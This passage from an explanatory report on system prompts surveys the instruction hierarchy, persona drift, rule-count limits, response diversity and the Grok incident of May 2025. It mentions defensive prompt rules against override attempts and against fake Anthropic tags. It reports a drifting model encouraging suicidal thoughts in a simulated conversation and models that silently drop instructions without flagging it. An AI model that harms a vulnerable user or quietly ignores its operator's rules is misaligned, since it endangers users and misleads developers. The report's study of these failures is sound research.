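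Other recent work changes the tasks used in training. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how the instructions relate to each other before they answer. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains models on 9,544 pairs of instructions, where each instruction applies to the text of the other. In one pair, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. This training raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B resisted conflicting instructions by 34.3 percentage points, and the rate for a Gemma 4 model by 19.4 points.

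### How models handle harmless conflicts

Many tests of the hierarchy involve people trying to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested low-stakes conflicts, such as a system message that asks for at least ten sentences and a user who asks for a blog post about Japan in fewer than five. They combined 100 tasks with six pairs of conflicting instructions and ran each combination twice, swapping which instruction came from the system and which from the user, for a total of 1,200 prompts. A program checked which instruction the reply followed.

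The table shows the results for the simplest version of the prompts. "Emphasised" means the system message added "You must always follow this constraint". "Labelled" means the prompt numbered the two instructions and stated which one took priority.

| Model | No conflict | System rule followed | Emphasised | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 37.2% |
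| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 75.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 71.4% |

The six models could follow the rules, but they usually dropped the system message's rule when the user asked for the opposite. Across all versions of the test, they followed the system message between 9.6% and 45.8% of the time. When neither instruction was ranked above the other, all six favoured lower case over capitals and ten or more sentences over fewer than five.

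Some of the results may have occurred because a length rule looks like a default, which a user may reasonably change. The emphasised version ruled this reading out fairly clearly, but even GPT-4o then obeyed less than two thirds of the time. Labels helped far more, but a developer can't number an instruction that a customer has not written yet.

Later commercial models seem to do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, five times each, on conflicts such as a user asking for a word that the system prompt bans. On rules about language, wording and format, GPT-5.4 kept to the system prompt in 97.9% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 91.7%. The average was 84.5%. The rules and scoring differ from those in *Control Illusion*, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but these differences alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

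On average, models stayed within permitted topics and views 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a complete ban on using tools only 53.2% of the time. If a shop doesn't want its chatbot to place orders, leaving out the ordering tool is therefore more reliable than forbidding the chatbot to use it.

The wording of the rule matters too. When users openly asked for something the system prompt ruled out, models kept to a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. The average rose to 93.2% when the prompt also closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. For one large Qwen 3 model, the figure rose from 33.1% to 70.6%. The bicycle shop might therefore write "Use three sentences at most, even if the customer asks for more". When a third version also prescribed a refusal, the average fell to 85.0%, but replies that kept the rule without giving the prescribed refusal counted as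 failures.

Open models still vary widely in how well they keep to the system prompt. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 of them on 1,080 invented scenarios with conflicting instructions. In one, the system message specifies one style of field name in a data file and the user asks for another. The competing instruction could also come from a tool or a saved note. The table shows how often models followed the developer's instruction when it came first, counting only replies that followed one of the two instructions.

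| Model family | Developer's line won |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 (0.8 to 122 billion parameters) | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% |

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow the hierarchy, which probably explains much of the difference, though their chat format also differs. They sometimes did nothing. Counting those replies, the larger model followed the developer's instruction 51% of the time and the smaller one 35%. Most of the instructions were single neutral lines, so the results show what happens when a developer states a preference without claiming that it takes priority.

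The models rarely mention that they have dropped an instruction. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for phrases that flag a conflict or hedge, and found them in at most 2.92% of any model's replies. In *Control Illusion*, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 20.3%. A developer who reads only the replies may not notice that the model has not followed the system prompt.

### Moving text between the user's message and the system prompt

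Developers also put facts about the user into the system prompt, such as the user's age or profession. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters where such a fact appears. The study used six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all at temperature 0, and 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist" or "Christian". The description appeared either in the system prompt ("You are talking to...") or in the user's message ("I am...").

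The models then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups. Software measured how negative each text was, and the researchers calculated how much that score varied with the supposed reader. In five of the six models, it varied more when the reader's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The difference was largest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost absent in GPT-4o mini. Claude described centrists as people who help to preserve inequality when the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message did so.

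In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 situations, such as organ transplants, both with and without information about the user's identity. Five of the six models changed their rankings more when the identity was named in the system prompt than when it was named in the user's message. When the identity was only hinted at through tastes and habits, the larger models changed their rankings more if the hints were in the user's message.

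However, the two versions differed in wording as well as position. The system prompt told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. That extra instruction could easily explain the slanted description of centrists. The study is good evidence that a plausible line about the audience can bias a chatbot without the user knowing, but weaker evidence about the effect of position.

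Laddha and colleagues put the same developer instruction at the start of a conversation, either in the real system message or as labelled text in a user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed this instruction over a conflicting one less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The instruction hierarchy is meant to have the opposite effect. The surrounding text may be responsible, because the chat templates also put tool descriptions into the system message. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, no model showed this drop, and the gpt-oss models followed the instruction 11 to 14 points more often when it was in the developer message.

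The order of instructions also matters. When two conflicting lines appeared in the same message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When each line had its own message, that share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, and in most cases the models followed the later message. So if the shop's prompt asks for brief answers in one line and thorough ones further down, these models will mostly be brief. If the customer then asks for a thorough answer, the request for brevity largely loses the advantage of coming first.

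### Persona drift in long conversations

Persona drift is the gradual weakening of a persona or instruction as a conversation gets longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured it by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with each copy speaking once per round. Each copy had its own system prompt from a set of 100, which covered languages, characters, answer formats, facts to remember and multiple-choice replies.

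One prompt was "Always reply in French". To test whether the chatbot still obeyed it in a given round, the researchers replaced the other speaker's message in that round with a question about sightseeing in London and had the chatbot answer again. A program then estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The test questions did not become part of the conversation, so they could not remind the chatbot of its instructions.

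Across 200 conversations of eight rounds each, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also began to adopt the other speaker's instructions, which it could only pick up from that speaker's messages. The drift also occurred when the other speaker had no system prompt, so competing instructions were not the only cause.

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, which is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, and each spreads a total weight of 1 over all the tokens so far. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 50-token system prompt would get 10% of it in a text of 500 tokens and 1% in a text of 5,000.

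The researchers tracked the prompt's share of attention, π, in one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model. The share stayed almost constant while the chatbot was producing a reply and fell sharply from one turn to the next. If attention had been spread evenly over all the text, the share would have fallen steadily with every token. New text from the other speaker seems to matter more than length alone.

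Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that falling attention and drift occur together, not that one causes the other. Their attention data also came from 12 conversations with a different model from the one whose drift they measured. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews other explanations, including a limited ability to ignore distracting text and a trained tendency to say what the user seems to want. If a user chats informally for an hour, a formal chatbot might become less formal for all of these reasons at once.

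Models drift more when they have more rules to follow. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of such tests, reports that adherence to a single rule fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last, while adherence to several rules fell by more than 38%. When the user introduced the rules one after another, the drop exceeded 40%.

The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by Anthropic researchers, examined the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers calculated a direction much like a persona vector by comparing each model's ordinary Assistant with its average across 275 prompted characters, from a consultant to a ghost. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual Assistant persona.

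The models stayed near the Assistant during coding, how-to questions and other well-defined tasks, but drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama moved steadily away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. A companionship app will get many more conversations that cause drift than a bicycle shop's chatbot, which will mostly get well-defined questions.

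The axis measures distance from the persona that training produced, which may not be the one the developer asked for. A chatbot that plays a pirate as instructed would sit far from the Assistant end. A model could also stay close to the Assistant end while breaking an instruction to reply in three sentences.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in how they described themselves and in their tone. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues. The two studies used different models and measures, and a long session in which an agent writes and runs code puts far more text in the context than an ordinary chat about programming.

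### Remedies for drift

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instructions. Li and colleagues inserted the system prompt again, hidden from the user, before some or all of the user's messages. They compared this with two other methods, both of which need access to the software that runs the model.

One of these, classifier-free guidance, computes the probabilities of the next token twice, with and without the system prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

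log p̂(w) = log p(w) + α [log p(w | s) − log p(w)]

Here w is a possible next token and s is the system prompt. Suppose a French word has a probability of 0.1 without the prompt and 0.4 with it. At α = 1, its probability stays at 0.4. At α = 1.5, it rises to about 0.62 after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, treating all other tokens as a single alternative. The method requires two calculations for every token.

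The other method, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. At k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the share for the rest of the conversation drops from 96% to 80%.

All three methods made the chatbot keep to its prompt more often, and all three lowered its score on the MMLU exam. At settings that lowered MMLU scores by about the same amount, classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly later on. Split-softmax did best early in the conversation, and repetition did best in the later rounds. Repetition looks like the better choice for most developers, because drift is a problem in later rounds and they can't change how a rented model distributes its attention. The comparison used only five system prompts and one model from 2023.

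The shop could repeat its three sentences 20 times without adding much to the context, but repeating a 5,000-token prompt 20 times would add 100,000 tokens. A short reminder of the rules the model is most likely to stop following uses fewer tokens. *Instruction Capacity* reports that when many requirements have accumulated, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores adherence to 90–100%.

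Anthropic uses a reminder of this kind in its own apps. According to the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic may add a "long_conversation_reminder" to the end of the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions. Claude should follow it when relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. The prompt lists five other reminders, on subjects such as images and intellectual property. Anthropic may send these when a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) detects something relevant.

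The reminder appears near the reply, where recent text tends to have more influence, but it is part of the user's message, which ranks below the system prompt. The system prompt therefore tells Claude in advance to expect reminders. It also tells Claude to be cautious with tagged text in a user's message, even if the text is presented as coming from Anthropic, and states that genuine reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions. Anthropic gives no figures for how well the reminder works.

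Results from other models suggest that placing an instruction later makes a model more likely to follow it but doesn't guarantee that it will. When Laddha and colleagues moved the developer's instruction after the competing one, gpt-oss followed the developer's instruction 12 to 20 percentage points more often, and Qwen 3 followed it 20 to 48 points more often. Even then, Qwen 3 followed it most of the time in only 3 of 10 configurations.

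Agents often summarise a long conversation to save space, a step called compaction. *ContextEcho* found that compaction did not reliably reset the persona. A short text restating the persona, called an anchor, moved all 23 models back towards the usual assistant tone. But on some separate formatting rules, the anchor worked no better than a text of the same structure that didn't mention a persona. A developer who wants three-sentence answers should therefore repeat that rule itself.

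Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping, which acts on the model's internal activity. When that activity moves outside its normal range along the Assistant Axis, the method pulls it back to the limit. This reduced harmful and bizarre replies without reducing the models' abilities. As with persona vectors, a business that rents its model normally can't use this method. Activation capping also holds the model to its trained persona, so it might well interfere when a developer wants a different one, such as a pirate.

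### How many instructions a model can follow at once

A prompt can also fail in the first reply because it has too many rules. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow every rule in 86% of replies when there are 3 rules, but in only 36% when there are 20.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 1 to 12 rules at a time, using only rules that a program could check. Once there were seven rules, the best model followed all of them in less than half of its replies. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

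In one of Vasileva's examples, a model with eight rules followed each about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would follow all eight less than 0.1% of the time (0.41⁸). The failures must therefore cluster in certain replies or combinations of rules. A developer cannot work out from the 41% average how often a customer gets a fully correct reply.

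Rules can also interfere with each other. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models style rules for writing Python programs. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, and 20% of the time when it had five others to follow. Claude 3.5's rate fell from 97% to 2%.

Newer and larger models handle additional rules better, up to a point. In *LIFT* (2026), models wrote documents with separate rules for each section. Each step up in the number of rules elsewhere in the document lowered GPT-5.5's success on a given rule by 1.5%, compared with 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. This advantage did not carry over to tasks where all the rules applied to the same text. In *Instruction Capacity*, none of five models could reliably follow 80 rules at once, and almost every reply broke at least one, however the developers presented the rules.

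This makes it surprising that commercial prompts with hundreds of instructions work at all. They probably work partly because few of the instructions apply to any one reply. The Opus 5 rules on children's medicines don't apply to an answer about bicycle chains, whereas "use three sentences at most" applies every time. A developer shortening a prompt should look first at the rules that apply to every reply.

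The order of the rules can help too, but the best order depends on the model. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that Llama, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek models followed rules near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with rules near the end. A shop that switches from Llama to Claude, for example, may need to move its most important rule from the top of the list to the bottom. Nearly all the models tested did noticeably worse with more than 15 rules.

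## What consistency costs in variety

The bicycle shop's chatbot should give every customer the same refund terms. But suppose customers ask it to name a new bike, and it suggests "Blue Lightning" to nearly all of them. Each may be happy with the name until they find out that other customers' bikes have it too.

The shop lacks response diversity here, which means replies to the same request that differ in ideas and not only in wording. Post-training has already narrowed the range of replies, and a system prompt usually narrows it further by design.

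### When sameness is a fault

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) observes that creative writing and brainstorming mostly reward variety. But the replies have to differ in a useful way. Changing three words in a riddle, for example, doesn't make it a new riddle. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight kinds according to what could usefully differ between two replies.

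| Kind of request | Example | What could usefully differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The number |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the result |
| Open design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
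| Encyclopaedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Which facts the reply emphasises |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, genre and so on |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The point of view |

A question about the shop's refund terms belongs in the top row, and a request for a bike name belongs under creative writing.

To test these definitions, the researchers showed 22 people 105 pairs of replies from GPT-4o. Half judged without guidance whether the two replies were meaningfully different, and the other half applied the definitions. The two groups' majority verdicts agreed closely. Language models that applied the definitions also matched the unguided verdicts well, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. A common automatic measure that compares the overall meaning of two texts reached 0.78, and one that compares their vocabulary reached 0.63.

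Using a system prompt to request variety in general can produce differences that aren't useful. Jain and colleagues compared a general instruction to generate several replies with "diverse values" to instructions that specified what should vary. For a mathematics problem, the specific instruction was that only one answer is correct and each reply should use a different method. For creative writing, it was to vary the tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure.

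Each request received five replies. On questions with one correct answer, the general instructions to vary replies produced two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the specific instructions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet kept to a single answer. On mathematics problems, the specific instructions produced two or three methods, while the general ones produced no variety of method. The specific instructions also increased useful variety on open-ended requests in all five models tested.

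For this to work, the model first had to sort each request into the right category. The commercial models did so about 85% of the time and the small open ones about half the time. A business with a narrow product can avoid this step by naming the tasks in its system prompt. The bicycle shop might write, "Give the refund terms exactly as stated below. If a customer wants a name for a bike, offer five on different themes."

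How much quality fell as variety rose depended partly on how the researchers measured both. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general-purpose scoring model, more variety meant sharply lower quality. When they defined variety to suit each task and graded quality with task-specific checklists, the commercial models lost hardly any quality.

### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

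How uniform replies are in practice is a matter of dispute. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, selected 100 open-ended requests that people had really made to chatbots and drew 50 replies to each from every model, at a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.9. Software turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs of replies by their cosine similarity:

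cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising". Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page, which is less surprising because both come from Alibaba. In the best-known example, 25 models responded to a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the replies, Jiang and colleagues saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They warned that repeated exposure to such text could make people's thinking more uniform.

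Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 newer models. A language model then identified what each reply compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of replies, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared less often. (The shares overlap because some replies offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 replies from the earlier study's data, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets of replies therefore have one dominant image and many rare ones, not two groups.

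Most of the rarer images appeared only in replies that listed several metaphors, and those lists came mainly from five of the models. Of the 617 replies that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used a river, so a user who asks for one metaphor will usually get a river. The variety in these single-metaphor replies was equivalent to only 1.86 equally common images, compared with 6.23 when the lists were included.

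Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the 0.8 threshold is more serious. A high similarity score means little unless we know how similar replies are when they express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with pairs of replies to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

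Some of the original finding holds up under this test. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, 61.2% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The newer models repeated themselves about as much as the older ones, with an average similarity of 0.805. The dominance of the river metaphor doesn't depend on embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues found that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so using it as the example exaggerates how uniform replies are on other topics.

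They also rejected the conclusion that only changes to training could fix the problem, because the main evidence for it was the failure of a single sampling method. The current version of the Hivemind paper is more cautious than the wording they quote. It describes the two groups as regions on a map and calls training one part of a broader solution.

### How varied people are

Neither side measured how much people's metaphors vary. The river is an ancient image for time, so many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from paid participants online, but stopped because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

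Other tasks allow a comparison. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) used human answers to two standard creativity tests and passages of Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human answer as covered if the embedding of at least one model reply was close enough to the answer's own embedding. For a fair comparison, they checked how many of the same answers a second group of people covered with an equal number of replies.

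| Share of human answers covered | Unusual uses for an object | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models at T = 0.3 | 21% | 22% | 40% |
| Models at T = 1 | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Other people | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The models mostly missed the less typical answers. In the fan fiction, they covered passages with familiar characters and settings more often than passages in fragmentary prose or with characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Adding more models helped less each time, and all the models together still covered less than the second group of people did.

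This is the best evidence here that models are less varied than people, but the five models tested were small open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison is also between one model and many people. People bring different backgrounds to a task, while a chatbot with a fixed system prompt starts every conversation from the same description of itself.

### Remedies that keep the same prompt

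Raising the temperature is the obvious way to get more variety where a model still allows it. In the table, raising it from 0.3 to 1 more than doubled coverage on both creativity tests. More replies fell outside the range of the human answers at the higher setting, but this may not be a defect. For unusual uses of an object, 92% of model replies fell within that range, compared with 90% of those from the second group of people.

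Temperatures above 1 seem to help much less. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found only small gains in GLM-5.3-flash between 1 and 2. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to each other for 200 rounds without a set topic. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 made the vocabulary of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, 36 times as large, but the conversation's average distance in meaning from its starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. At such a high temperature, a model can produce strings of unrelated words, which software that compares meanings probably rates as similar to one another.

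*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows why raising the temperature can fail to add variety even on a simple task. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the raw scores of the top two tokens differed by 14, which makes the first about 1.2 million (e¹⁴) times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1. Bringing the ratio down to 70:30 would take a temperature of about 17, but the API allows no more than 2.

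A developer might instead ask for variety in the system prompt. Tan and colleagues tested this by sampling ten replies to each open-ended question and grouping those that gave essentially the same answer. Telling the model to give diverse responses had little effect on the entropy of the groups.

This probably happens because each call is separate. The model has no access to the replies it gave other people, so it can't avoid repeating them, and a request for an unusual answer can produce the same unusual answer every time. For example, when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

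More elaborate wording did somewhat better in tests by Schaeffer and colleagues. They tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five produced more widely spread embeddings. With the strongest prompt, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 34%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more replies were too unclear to classify. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar pattern in brainstorming, where prompts made individual ideas more novel but different models still proposed much the same digital gadgets and services.

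A prompt can also reduce variety without the developer intending it. Many chatbots store a user's preferences and add them to later prompts. Tan and colleagues tested five of these memory systems with questions on the same general subject as a stored preference but about a different situation, where the preference did not need to decide the answer. Ten replies from GPT-6 Sol contained an average of 3.67 different answers without memory and 2.16 with a system called mem0. Across six models and all five systems, memory lowered the entropy of the answers, a measure of their variety, by 34%. Giving the models the user's full conversation history instead did not lower it on average, so the loss seems to come from reducing the history to a few relevant items.

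This kind of narrowing happens separately for each customer, so replies could remain varied across the whole customer base even as each customer sees less variety.

### Remedies that change the text or ask for several answers

When identical text leads to similar replies, a developer can get more variety by changing the text from one call to the next. The crudest way is to put random words in front of the question. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, asked four models questions such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" 100 times each. For the typical question, a single random word raised the number of different names across all 100 lists from 18 to 35 with Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding more random words made no significant difference. The method requires little extra computation and did not visibly harm the answers,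 but Agrawal and Goyal tested it only on lists.

Rewording the question changes more of the model's input. Tan and colleagues had a language model write ten versions of each question and collected one reply to each. This raised entropy in every condition but did not undo the effect of memory. Some of the increase may come from versions that asked for slightly different things.

Rewording has also helped with simulated surveys, in which a model answers as many different people. GPT-4o answered each question 50 times as the same person, and in 57% of cases it gave the same answer every time. Changing the phrasing and the order of the options between calls reduced the error against real survey results by 21%. Each wording pushes the model towards a different fixed answer, and the mixture happens to look more like a real population, although the added variety does not reflect the simulated person's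 uncertainty.

Another approach, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several possible answers and their probabilities in one reply. Software can then draw one of them with a proper random number generator. GPT-4o, which could not choose A 70% of the time, had no trouble writing down "A: 0.70, B: 0.30". The researchers measured the error as the total variation distance between the intended probabilities pᵢ and the observed ones qᵢ:

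TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Always answering A gives an error of ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.03 when the model described the probabilities and at least 0.43 with each of eight prompts that asked it to pick one answer at a time. On real survey questions, describing the results reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.22.

Verbalized sampling therefore works well for short answers such as bike names. For longer texts, the model has to write several complete versions in one reply, and the customer sees only one of them.

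### Drawing one of several system prompts

A developer can also keep several system prompts and let the software pick one at random for each reply. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, call their version of this SEPO, for System Prompt Ensemble Optimization. With K system prompts s₁ to s_K, each equally likely, the probability of a reply y to a request x is

p(y | x) = (1/K) Σₖ p(y | sₖ, x)

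Let diversity D be the average difference between two replies drawn independently, on some scale where 0 means that they are the same. Write Dᵢⱼ for the average difference between a reply under prompt i and a reply under prompt j. Then

D = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ

Two replies come from the same prompt with probability 1/K and from different prompts the rest of the time. If W is the average difference within a prompt and B the average difference between prompts, the sum becomes

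D = (1/K) W + (1 − 1/K) B

Suppose the shop has ten prompts for naming bikes, one based on mythology, another on weather, and so on. In this invented example, two names differ by 0.2 on average if they come from the same prompt and by 0.6 if they come from different prompts. If the shop picks a prompt at random for each name, two names have a 0.1 chance of sharing a prompt, so the diversity is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56. If the shop uses only the weather prompt, all names share a prompt and the diversity falls to 0.2. The random draw of tokens still varies the names, but nearly all will be about weather.

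Using one fixed prompt removes the variety that comes from differences between prompts. In terms of entropy, this variety corresponds to the mutual information I(S; Y) between the prompt S and the reply Y. It is zero with one prompt and at most log₂ K with K prompts, a limit of 3.3 bits for ten equally likely prompts. A single prompt could make up for the loss only if its replies varied much more, and simply asking for diversity does little to achieve that.

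Having many prompts is not enough either. If ten prompts differ in wording but lead to the same kind of reply, B is no larger than W, and the diversity stays at 0.2.

Chen and colleagues therefore choose prompts by the replies they produce. In each of ten rounds, a language model writes new candidates based on earlier ones. The software runs each candidate on five sample requests, rejects it if the replies are poor, and estimates how differently it makes the model behave from each prompt already chosen and from the default prompt. It then adds the candidate whose nearest neighbour is furthest away:

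next prompt = arg max_s min_j D̂(s, sⱼ)

Here D̂ is the estimated difference in behaviour, s is a candidate, and sⱼ runs over the chosen prompts and the default. The default serves only for comparison and is not in the final set. The whole search takes less than half an hour on two consumer graphics cards.

Tests of the method used three small open models and covered open-ended questions, creative writing and mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Flash scored the replies from 1 to 5.

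| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Min-p sampling | 3.75 | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| Verbalized sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
| Asking again for a different answer | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.94 |
| Ten prompts without the search | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| SEPO | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

SEPO scored 1.51 points higher than ordinary sampling on diversity and 2.34 higher on novelty, but 0.42 lower on quality. A score of 3 meant a competent reply to the request. Novelty measures how far a reply is from what the model writes by default, so ordinary sampling was almost certain to score lowest on it.

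Min-p sampling, which removes tokens far less likely than the top one, produced slightly less diverse replies than ordinary sampling. Jiang and colleagues also reported that this method failed, so these results support the objection that its failure is weak evidence about other remedies. Verbalized sampling produced the most novel replies, but their quality fell below 3. Writing several good answers at once may be especially hard for small models.

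Ten prompts that a language model wrote without any search produced about two thirds of SEPO's gain in diversity and nearly nine tenths of its gain in novelty, with about half the loss of quality. A developer could probably get much of the benefit by writing a few clearly different prompts.

A further test fixed the number of replies to each mathematics problem at 20, to separate the effect of the prompts from that of drawing more replies. An embedding-based diversity score rose from 0.071 with one optimised prompt to 0.101 with ten. The prompts also worked on larger models without a new search. Those found with Qwen3 1.7B raised the diversity score of Qwen3 32B by 1.28 points on creative requests and lowered its quality by 0.11. But language models did all the judging, so it is unclear how much of the added variety people would notice or like.

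Kong and colleagues' results look less encouraging, since none of their six alternative prompts and personas reliably broadened the conversations. But their models were continuing their own earlier text, which can make later replies return to the same themes. Kong and colleagues also ran most conditions only three times, so they could have missed a modest gain. SEPO draws a new prompt for each separate reply, so it suits single requests, such as a customer asking for one bike name, better than long conversations.

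In a longer chat, the shop should probably pick one prompt at random and keep it throughout, or the assistant's manner could change from one message to the next. All ten prompts should state the refund terms in the same words. The shop should also test each prompt separately, because a mistake in one would affect only a tenth of its customers and could easily go unnoticed.

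## How one change to a prompt reaches every conversation

If the bicycle shop uses one system prompt instead of ten, a mistake in it can affect every customer.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, each with a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others. We expect 10,000 failures. With N conversations and a failure probability of p, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that figure, is

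√(N p (1 − p)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5

The total will almost certainly fall between 9,500 and 10,500, so the developer can plan for it.

Now suppose that conversations never fail on their own, but the developer edits the prompt, and the edit has a 1% chance of breaking all of them. The expected number of failures is still 10,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million. The standard deviation becomes N√(p(1 − p)), or about 99,500, a thousand times as large as before.

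Most real failures are partly shared. If ρ is the correlation between failures in any two conversations, the standard deviation is

√(N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ])

The independent case is ρ = 0, and the fully shared case is ρ = 1. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 9,950, a hundred times its value in the independent case.

A single test conversation reveals an edit that breaks every conversation, but edits that do harm only in certain conversations are harder to find.

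### Grok in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, without authorisation. Grok then posted comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted by IT-Online). The person had bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Besides publishing its prompts, xAI promised to prevent employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

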